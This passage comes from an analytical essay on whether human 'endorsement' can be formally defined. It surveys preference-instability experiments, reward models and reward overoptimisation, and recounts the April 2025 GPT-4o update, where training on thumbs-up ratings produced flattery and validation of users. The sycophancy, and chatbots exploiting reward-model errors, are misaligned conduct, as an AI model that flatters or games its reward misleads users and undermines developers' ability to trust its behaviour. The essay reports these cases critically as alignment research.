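Misclicks explain little of this instability. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of them. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because on the hard pairs people took longer over their unusual answers (a median of eight seconds) than over their usual ones (six seconds). Answers were least stable when a person's other choices implied that she gave the two patients nearly equal priority, so she may have been indifferent. Endorsement could then be defined so that either choice is acceptable to her,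 although, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients would not be indifferent.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because each model of the same person drew on only one session, whereas the models of different people drew on all their sessions. Even an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly scored only 89% on the test of self-agreement.

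*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more people. The analysis covered 404 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person's sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). If the changes were pure noise, answers given a day apart would differ as much as answers given a week apart, so some people's views seem to have drifted.

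Some participants based their decisions on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A definition of endorsement should include changes of view but not the effects of fatigue, and researchers can't tell the two apart from the choices alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to know people's reasons.

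Asking people for their reasons can change their answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes participants in interviews about kidney allocation who changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while explaining their views, including two who did so about whether a patient's dependents should count. Others wanted more information and said that it might change their judgement. This looks more like learning than noise, since thinking about the question brought up considerations that mattered to them.

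### Whether people correct their inconsistencies

Many accounts of endorsement assume that people would correct their mistakes if they saw them. Economists have tested this with choices that violate independence, one of the coherence conditions behind utility functions. In an invented example, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides what Ana wins. The safe option pays £10 on tickets 1 to 25. The risky option pays £15 on tickets 1 to 20 and nothing on tickets 21 to 25. Under both options, tickets 26 to 100 pay £10 in one version of the choice and nothing in the other.

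People often choose the safe option when it guarantees £10 and the risky option in the other version. This breaks independence, because tickets that pay the same whichever option they choose have affected their choice. The economist Maurice Allais thought such choices were reasonable. The statistician Leonard Savage defended independence but broke it when Allais gave him a similar problem. He then changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

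In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 subjects hypothetical problems of this kind, presented arguments about their choices and let them choose again. Few changed their answers. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) notes that a 2024 replication also found that violations persisted after people heard Savage's argument.

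That repetition used real payments and 147 subjects, each of whom saw an argument against her own choice. Sixty people broke the principle before seeing the argument and 61 did afterwards, although 32 had switched to following it and 33 had switched to breaking it. Some of the switching may have been noise, since no group chose again without seeing an argument. But the result gives little support to the idea that reflection leads everyone to Savage's view.

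In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion with 110 subjects, most of them students. They first asked whether subjects wanted choices made for them according to each of six axioms. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so subjects judged each rule without knowing what they might win. About 85% accepted the axioms, but only about 10% accepted "control axioms" that reversed them, such as a rule that gives C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C.

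The subjects then chose between actual lotteries. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. The experimenters showed them each conflict and let them change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. The results varied greatly between rules:

| Rule the subject had accepted | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
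|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Adding an option never changes which of two others is chosen | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, subjects changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

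Much of the apparent disagreement with Slovic and Tversky comes from pooling the six axioms. For independence, people revised their choices in only about a third of conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people, who changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its reverse. This suggests that some people were trying to be consistent with a rule they had accepted, whether or not it was sensible.

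Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found good evidence that people treat violations of transitivity and of the rule about adding an option as mistakes, but no good evidence for the other axioms. Their own experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for adding an option, with smaller effects. They suggest people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

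The experiments also asked people to reflect on different things. Slovic and Tversky's subjects considered arguments about particular choices, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's accepted a general rule before seeing a case where following it might be unattractive. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend this approach by arguing that subjects then judge their choices by their own principles rather than by an expert's advice. But people accept a rule more easily when they can't see its drawbacks.

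Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to make those costs visible. They left out the reversed rules, whose absurdity might have made the real axioms look better, and let everyone revise, including people who had not accepted an axiom. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. For example:

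| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore better according to an axiom called dominance. The display also shows a 20% chance that someone who takes the first lottery will get nothing when the second would have given her €30. If she expects to regret that, she may have a reason to prefer the second.

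Where subjects' behaviour was clear enough to classify, about 70% of violations were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the axiom and in the end did not want it to choose for them. Intentional violations were also the majority for transitivity, but not for dominance. These results show that someone can accept a principle in the abstract but reject it on reflection in a particular case. The 70% is not an estimate of how often people reject the axioms in general, because Herweg and colleagues deliberately chose lotteries where regret might give people a reason to break them. A definition of endorsement would have to specify whether the abstract judgement or the judgement about the case prevails.

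### Defending positions people never took

People's reasons might help identify what they endorse, as Keswani and colleagues hope, but experiments on "choice blindness" suggest caution. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. A trick built into the survey then reversed two of each person's stated attitudes, so that someone who had supported a position appeared to have opposed it.

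Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. They often gave coherent and unequivocal arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. The other 31% noticed both reversals, though one would expect fewer than 25% to do so if noticing one had no bearing on noticing the other. Some people may have held firmer views, or noticing one reversal may have made them watch for another.

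Misleading people about what they chose may change what they prefer. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta et al., 2014) describes earlier experiments in which researchers secretly replaced the option someone had chosen with the one they had rejected. People often explained why they had "chosen" the rejected option, and some studies found that they liked it more right afterwards.

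These findings don't prove that people have no moral views. Someone who sees her own answer on a form has good evidence that she gave it, and few people expect a survey to change their answers. A definition of endorsement could also correct the error by requiring Ana to know the relevant facts, including what she said a minute ago. That is the easiest kind of idealisation to justify. The findings are a stronger objection to using people's explanations to test what they endorse. If Ana can argue well for a plan she has just rejected, her arguments are weak evidence that she endorses it.

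### Informed discussion and persuasion

Under most definitions of endorsement, people would have more time and information than a survey gives them. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that provided some of both. More than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues, and a control group answered the same questions without taking part. Beforehand, Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of 49 policy proposals. Afterwards they were closer on 22 of the 26, and the movement was statistically significant on 19 of those.

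The control group makes it unlikely that events in the news caused these changes. The voters had learned more about the policies and heard from people the policies would affect, so their new opinions more plausibly count as considered. But PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, indicates that people ultimately went back to their old views. They may have forgotten what they learned or judged it less important once they were home. A definition based on a person's latest judgement would select the old view in either case, but that seems right only if the person hadn't forgotten what they learned.

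Discussion can also be one-sided. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which AI models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. A change of view alone doesn't show whether someone learned something or gave way to a skilled advocate, because good evidence could have changed their view just as much.

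Persuasion may be better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI system tried to either strengthen or weaken people's stated views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. Losing confidence can be a sign of learning, since many political questions are harder than they look, but it would be a problem for a definition of endorsement that requires confident approval. If Ana had forbidden her assistant to spend money without asking, the assistant might remove her endorsement of that rule just by discussing it with her.

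### Noise, order effects and learning

A definition can handle random noise fairly easily by using the answer a person would give most often. If Ana favours patient A 86% of the time and her answers are independent, a majority of five answers will favour A about 98% of the time. Repetition doesn't help much if she is near 50%, but "undetermined" would then be an accurate description of her view. However, her answers are least stable in close cases, which, as Boerstler and colleagues note, reveal the most about where her priorities switch.

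Some of the instability measured in the kidney experiments may come from which patient appeared on the left, because the experiments shuffled the layout. Averaging over layouts would remove this effect without harm, since a patient's place on the screen is irrelevant to who should get the kidney. The order of arguments is different because it decided whether Ana endorsed the plan for her subscriptions, and the experiments on axioms give no reason to think such effects are harmless.

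A definition of considered approval should follow a change of opinion, rather than average it away, only when the change comes from learning, which is hard to recognise. One reasonable test is whether people keep a new opinion after getting accurate information and hearing the best replies from the other side. This would exclude opinions that depend on a false survey record or a one-sided conversation. It would help less with the voters who returned to their old opinions, because they had already heard from the other side.

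None of these experiments involved ideal reflection. The kidney participants usually answered in under ten seconds, Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions lasted about an hour, and even the voters had only a weekend. People who wavered might settle on an answer after years of careful thought, and even steady answers might change if people knew more. Anyone who expects reflection to produce a definite result should at least predict that people's answers become more stable as they think longer with better information. Researchers could test this by giving similar people the same material in different orders over several months and measuring whether their answers converge.

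## How well learned models predict approval, and what happens when they are optimised

One of Turing's arguments was that his machines could compute large classes of familiar numbers. The nearest counterpart for approval is a trained model that predicts people's judgements in many different cases. Developers already use such models to train chatbots, so there is plenty of evidence about how accurate they are and what happens when another system is optimised to get high scores from them.

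### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses people prefer. It usually learns from comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method, which uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

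P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two responses. This is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and β at 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, as dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*_A) shows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

With no gap, the model predicts that people will choose each response half the time. With a gap of 2, it predicts that they will choose A 88% of the time, since 1/(1 + 0.135) is about 0.88. With a gap of 4, it predicts 98%.

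Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is log(1 + exp(*r*_rejected − *r*_chosen)). If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the other, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the penalty is 2.13, so confident mistakes are penalised most. If 88 of 100 people prefer a short reply to a long one, the gap between the two replies' scores should end up close to 2. The gap would be the same if each person picked the short reply 88% of the time, so we can't tell from the scores whether 12 people firmly disagreed or everyone was slightly unsure.

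Developers then use the reward model in place of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler method, called best-of-*n*, has the chatbot write *n* responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### How often reward models are right

*RewardBench 2* tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. Most come with four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 84.1%. It was right 98% of the time when the wrong responses were off topic, but only 66% of the time when it had to judge whether a response followed a precise instruction, such as to avoid the letter "u". These figures measure how well models recognise good answers more than how well they predict approval. Malik and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers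 because they regard people's preferences as too subjective for the purpose.

Reward models can do much worse when tested on what people actually chose. *WildReward* (2026) lists one that scored 90.2% on the original RewardBench and 61.0% on a collection of human preferences, where guessing would score about 50%.

Some of this shortfall comes from people disagreeing. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest, agreement among the other five was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had annotators relabel pairs that other people had labelled. Without AI tools, they matched the original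 label on 81% of the uncontroversial pairs and 76% of the potentially controversial ones.

A model can predict people's preferences more accurately than people agree with each other, so the rate of agreement between people is not a ceiling on a model's accuracy. Suppose each person independently prefers response A with 80% probability. Two people will then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time. In the Skywork experiment, annotators who had help from a language model and could see relevant earlier examples matched 93% and 84% of the original labels, well above the rates for unaided annotators.

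Individual tastes are harder to predict than general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of answers that were both accurate and helpful, but only one of which met the particular user's criteria. The best model picked that one 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. Most of the tests gave the models no information about the user, so the results mainly reflect how far general taste overlaps with personal taste. Adding the user's raw history made standard reward models worse, because they had not been trained to use it.

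### Predicting particular people

A definition of what Ana would endorse has to be right about Ana, so studies that predict specific individuals' answers are a better test. These studies usually compare the accuracy of the predictions with how often people give the same answer when researchers ask them again.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. They then asked language models to answer as each person would on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, gives these results:

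| What the simulation used | Matched the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The fourth row is 92% of the level people reached themselves, but demographic facts alone reach 76%, because many answers are easy to guess from someone's age, sex and so on. The interview and survey answers together close about 12 of the 19 points between demographics and people's own consistency. These answers did not improve predictions of what participants would do in economic games with real money, where the simulated people also behaved more rationally than the real ones.

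Simulations based on more answers from each person give similar headline figures. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated 12 behavioural studies using simulations that drew on more than 500 answers from each participant. Earlier work had found these simulations 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency. They could reproduce average effects, but contained little information about which individuals differed from the average. Shuffling a perfect set of predictions among the participants, for example, would leave every average unchanged but match the predictions to the wrong people. A pollster could use a model like this to estimate averages, but it would be nearly useless for predicting Ana's own answers.

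People's reactions to their own chatbot conversations are less predictable still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without personal information remembered by the chatbot. Ten of them repeated the task three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), and in 34 of the 46 (74%) where they had originally called one answer "much better". A reward model trained on other participants' choices predicted these clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. The trained model therefore predicted people's clear preferences about as well as people repeated them, though this comparison relies on a retest of only ten people.

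These studies are fairly good evidence that a model can learn what people approve of at the moment they are asked. None of them measures endorsement, because people can repeat an answer after two weeks without having learned or thought about anything in between.

### Why accuracy on a sample is not enough

A model's percentage accuracy describes only the cases in the test, so it can't by itself establish a formalisation thesis, which covers every case. If the test cases resemble the training data, the model can score well by using features that happen to correlate with approval in familiar cases.

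Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for this. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's across 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in a way that altered the meaning. These are some average ratings, with negative numbers for immoral acts:

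| What the person does | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cuts off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Always pays debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Always pays debts before buying food for their children | −0.32 | 3.81 |

The model's ratings barely changed. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and current models may well distinguish shaming from shaving. The experiment still shows how a model can match people's judgments on hundreds of cases while following a different rule. The primitive recursive functions failed as a definition of calculation in the same way.

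Optimisation makes rare errors matter much more. In an invented example, a chatbot's replies are worth anything from 0 to 5 to the user, with every value equally likely, except that 1% of them are harmful and worth −5. The reward model scores the ordinary replies exactly right but gives every harmful one 8. It would rank about 98% of random pairs correctly, better than any of the models above. The chatbot now writes several replies and keeps the one with the highest score:

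| Replies to choose from | Average score of the chosen reply | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| 256 | 7.8 | −4.2 |

Choosing from four replies is clearly better than taking the first. With 64, nearly half of the chosen replies are harmful, and with 256, 92% are. The score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would think the replies were steadily improving. The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but choosing from more replies makes it more likely that the chosen one is a reply the model has mistakenly scored too high.

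### What happens in practice

Real reward models produce similar curves. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges because asking people to judge every response would have been expensive. The experimenters trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's judgements, then optimised chatbots to score well on the proxies. The gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

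For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* measures how far the chatbot's responses have moved from those it gave before the optimisation (technically, it is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence). α governs the initial improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for instance, the gain is 1 when *d* is 1 and peaks at about 1.36 when *d* is 2.7. By the time *d* reaches 7.4 the gain is gone, and further training makes the chatbot worse than it was at the start.

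In these experiments, penalising the chatbot for moving too far raised the proxy score at any given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. Stopping early works better in principle, but it requires knowing where the gold score peaks.

Later work also found over-optimisation in methods that skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for people's. Smaller models in particular exploited simple features such as response length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the curve depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, and so how far a developer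 with a given amount of data should optimise. More data presumably delays the peak, but a developer who keeps optimising will still pass it.

Benchmark accuracy does not always predict how well a reward model will perform under optimisation. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the choices. They also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, while some of the highest scorers gave poor results because they came from a different model family than the chatbot. Malik and colleagues conclude that high benchmark scores are necessary for good training but "not sufficient". Ma and colleagues report that their personalised benchmark predicts performance under optimisation better than earlier personalised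 benchmarks.

A reward model's errors do the most damage when they all favour the same kind of answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that existing reward models favoured answers containing personal information far more often than users did. A chatbot optimised against these models would be rewarded for mentioning a user's job and hobbies even when the user would rather it didn't. When the experimenters instructed chatbots to personalise aggressively, users preferred the version without personal information by 49% to 35%.

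A perfect reward model would remove these errors, but the chatbot would then be optimising approval itself. If people approve of answers they wouldn't endorse, the chatbot would learn to give those answers.

### An update that users liked

This seems to be roughly what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes that made more use of memory and recent data. In the company's early assessment, these changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

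Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

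The GPT‑4o update reached everyone on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. By then it had concluded that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It called the decision to launch "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

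The reward signal was a roughly accurate guide to what users would approve of, since those who tried the update did approve. The problem was using that approval as the target. Liang and colleagues found the same gap between initial approval and later judgement in their shopping experiment, but their evidence came from customers who changed their own ratings. For the update, most of the evidence for the later judgement comes from OpenAI's staff. The company gives no figures for how many of the users who had liked the update came to regret it, and some may have gone on liking it. It is reasonable to guess that users would not have endorsed the update on reflection, but these data do not measure that.

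Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think such cases are typical. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but in the moment they reward agreement. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train AI systems to solve users' problems competently, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would check these against outside standards such as forecasting scores. They make honesty a fixed limit because a system judged purely by results might learn to tell helpful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. Yet they justify the scheme as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. That is an appeal to endorsement, so the proposal still requires knowing what people would endorse, even though it no longer uses approval as the training signal.

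### Learning from reasons

Comparisons record what someone chose but not why. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the chatbot says it doesn't speak whatever language that is and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it names the two words it can't interpret and asks for context. An annotator preferred the second. A model might learn from this choice that people like detail, but the annotator had written that the first response seemed snarky and dismissive. The two explanations would lead the model to behave differently when a short reply is also kind.

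Bell and colleagues use these written reasons to draft a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language for training an AI system. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle. The method then groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps those that best predict people's choices. It adds principles from a survey that asked people how AI should behave in general, because people comparing everyday replies seldom mention rare dangers. For example, they have no reason to mention vile content if the chatbot already refuses to write it.

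Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for wider use. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the preferred constitution emphasised ethics and safety more in its answers.

Using people's reasons as well as their choices probably brings a model closer to what they would endorse, because the reasons rule out some explanations that fit the choices equally well. But the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can give fluent reasons for positions they never held. The experiments on axioms also found that people approve of a list of principles more easily than they accept what those principles imply in a particular case.

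*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues for representing values with more structure than choices or written principles provide. If someone puts career before relationships, a list of her preferences looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Written principles can express the difference, but they can express a slogan or a passing fashion as easily as a value. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. One approach it mentions represents a value as a policy for what to pay attention to when choosing. An assistant built on such a model might establish that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy, not about living as long as possible.

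Such a model could separate Ana's interest in exercise from her guilt about the gym, which no reward model in this section tries to do. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical. Someone would also have to write the grammar, which they suggest should allow what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, and exclude addictions and fads. Most people could probably sort these examples without a formal model, which raises the question of why an AI system would need one.

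### Whether the ordinary concept is enough

On one view, a learned model doesn't need a formal definition of "endorse". People learn to use the word well enough without one, and a model trained on a large amount of human writing has seen it and related words used in many situations. Negozio (2025) takes the same position on the word "aligned" in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*. He holds that ordinary use fixes the word's meaning, that a superintelligent system could infer that meaning more reliably than any individual person, and that a rigid definition would only introduce loopholes.

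There are good reasons for this view. Programmers got software to recognise cats in a video by training it, not by defining a cat, and the view extends that approach to endorsement. It also avoids a problem that every explicit definition of endorsement has had so far, which is failing to distinguish converting Bob to conspiracy theories from teaching him the violin. A competent speaker can see the difference even though the numbers are the same.

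It is less certain whether current models have learned exactly the ordinary concept. The beard example suggests that some earlier ones had not. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compares models' ratings of how moral an action is with their ratings of other kinds of goodness, such as how grammatical a sentence is, and finds that some models conflate them. Someone who thought an act less kind because its description had a misplaced comma would not fully understand kindness. These faults may well disappear as models improve.

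Even if they did, knowing what a word means wouldn't make a system act on it. Negozio considers this objection himself, asking what would force a superintelligence to treat the word as people do. GPT-4o had very likely been trained on enough text to explain what flattery is and why a good adviser avoids it, and OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The updated model flattered people anyway, because training had rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up. Similarly, Ana's assistant might answer correctly that she would regret losing the newspaper archive, and still cancel the subscription because its training rewarded her delight on Monday. Researchers can look for such gaps directly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) studies when models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour, and has models rate statements such as an intention to use independent judgement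 on moral dilemmas.

A developer could try to close the gap by making the concept itself the reward, with one language model judging whether Ana would endorse each action and the assistant training on those verdicts. But the judge would then be another reward model, and the assistant would learn to exploit its errors. A judge can also become more confident without becoming more reliable. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) studies models trained on moral arguments that they scored themselves, which made them more decisive but also easier to sway. The paper therefore tests separately whether a verdict changes when the options are reordered and whether it changes when a user gives a slanted account of events.

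Ordinary usage also leaves some important cases unsettled. When Ana's verdict on a plan depends on the order in which she hears the arguments, competent speakers may disagree about whether she endorses it, and a model that had learned the word "endorse" perfectly would reproduce their uncertainty. A system strongly optimised to find endorsed plans could select exactly these cases, where a small push in either direction decides the verdict.

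An explicit definition would not make a system pursue endorsement either, since a system can represent a formula without acting on it. But critics could find some of the definition's mistakes by reasoning before anyone trained a system on it, as Carroll and colleagues did when they found the flaw in judging Bob's conversion by his final preferences. Developers have to test for mistakes when a concept exists only in a network's weights, and OpenAI's tests missed one that became obvious within days of release.

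## Whether such a thesis can be proved

Critics can find mistakes in an explicit definition by reasoning about it. A proof that the definition matches what people would endorse would show that no mistakes remain.

Many logicians think nobody can prove the Church-Turing thesis, and their reason applies to any formalisation thesis. A proof needs exact premises, and "effective method" has no exact definition. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) traces this view to Church and Kleene. Kleene wrote that the thesis "cannot be proved" because the original notion is vague. László Kalmár argued that mathematicians should not even try to define such concepts exactly, because what falls under them changes as mathematics develops. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes Turing, who placed the thesis "between a theorem and a definition".

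### Informal concepts in proofs

Mendelson thought it "completely unwarranted" to call the thesis unprovable just because one side of it is vague. Mathematicians define a function as a set of ordered pairs, so squaring is the set (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on. They accept that this captures the older idea of a rule giving one output for each input, although the concept of a set is no clearer than that of a function. Exact definitions also depend on concepts that people understand only informally.

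Some accepted proofs involve informal concepts. In *Squeezing arguments*, the logician Peter Smith (2010) cites the proof that people can calculate some functions that are not primitive recursive. Textbooks call this result a theorem, even though "can calculate" is informal. To prove it, it is enough to describe one such function and see that a person could calculate it.

Definitions of endorsement can be refuted in the same way. Anyone who thinks Alice did not really endorse eating badly has a counterexample to the definition that relies on her final preferences. Proving a definition right is much harder, because the proof has to cover every case.

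### Squeezing a concept between two exact ones

Kreisel found a way to cover every case for at least one informal concept. The method needs two exact conditions. One, S, has to be plainly sufficient for the informal concept I, and the other, N, has to be plainly necessary. Then

S ⊆ I ⊆ N

where ⊆ means that every case on the left is also on the right. If mathematicians can prove that everything satisfying N also satisfies S, all three cover the same cases, because there is no room left for I to differ from the other two. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) treats this "squeezing argument" as one form of a more general method of Kreisel's.

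Kreisel applied it to validity in a basic system of logic. Informally, an argument is valid if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. "Every dog is a mammal, Rex is a mammal, so Rex is a dog" is invalid. If "dog" means "multiple of 4", "mammal" means "even number" and "Rex" means 6, the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Here S is having a proof in a standard system of rules, and N is having no counterexample of this kind among the whole numbers. Logicians can prove that every argument without such a counterexample has a proof, so the gap closes. For most concepts it stays open:

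| Informal concept | Sufficient condition | Necessary condition | Does the second imply the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | It has a proof | It has no counterexample in whole numbers | Yes |
| Tall man | He is over seven feet | He is over five feet | No, he could be six feet |
| Plan Ana endorses | She approves at every stage of reflection | She approves at some stage | No, she could change her mind |

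Even for validity, the argument works only after someone makes the informal notion more precise. Smith points out that everyday usage does not settle whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. Someone first has to decide that validity can't depend on the meaning of "water". *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* concludes that such arguments fail to single out one informal notion of validity. The mathematician Tim Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, adds that the step connecting the informal concept with S and N is not mathematical, because people just have to accept it.

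In Ana's case, both conditions become exact once someone specifies the stages of her reflection, but people could dispute the specification. Soares's operator, whose system abandoned his friend, approves at every stage he reaches because he never learns the truth. The stages would therefore have to include learning the relevant facts.

If they do, closing the gap would require proving that whatever Ana approves at one stage, she approves at every stage, so that reflection never changes her verdict. This is false of anyone who has ever changed her mind, so it cannot be proved.

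A better pair of conditions would ignore temporary changes. S could require that Ana settles on approval whatever order she hears the arguments in, and N could require that she does so in at least one order. If she would dislike a plan for a week and then permanently approve of it in every order, the plan would no longer be in the gap.

The missing theorem would now be that the order in which a person considers the arguments makes no difference to her final verdict. Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved a theorem like this for the lambda calculus. Similarly, someone working out (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) gets 25 whichever bracket she starts with. But Ana's verdict on letting the assistant manage her subscriptions did depend on the order, and the two versions of her disagreed even more after going over the arguments again.

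Squeezing does give an answer for some plans. A plan to spend Ana's savings on bricks and then eat the bricks fails N, and a plan to correct an overcharge on her phone bill probably satisfies S. The plans that satisfy N but not S are the disputed ones, and they are the main reason for wanting a definition.

### Deriving the Church-Turing thesis from axioms

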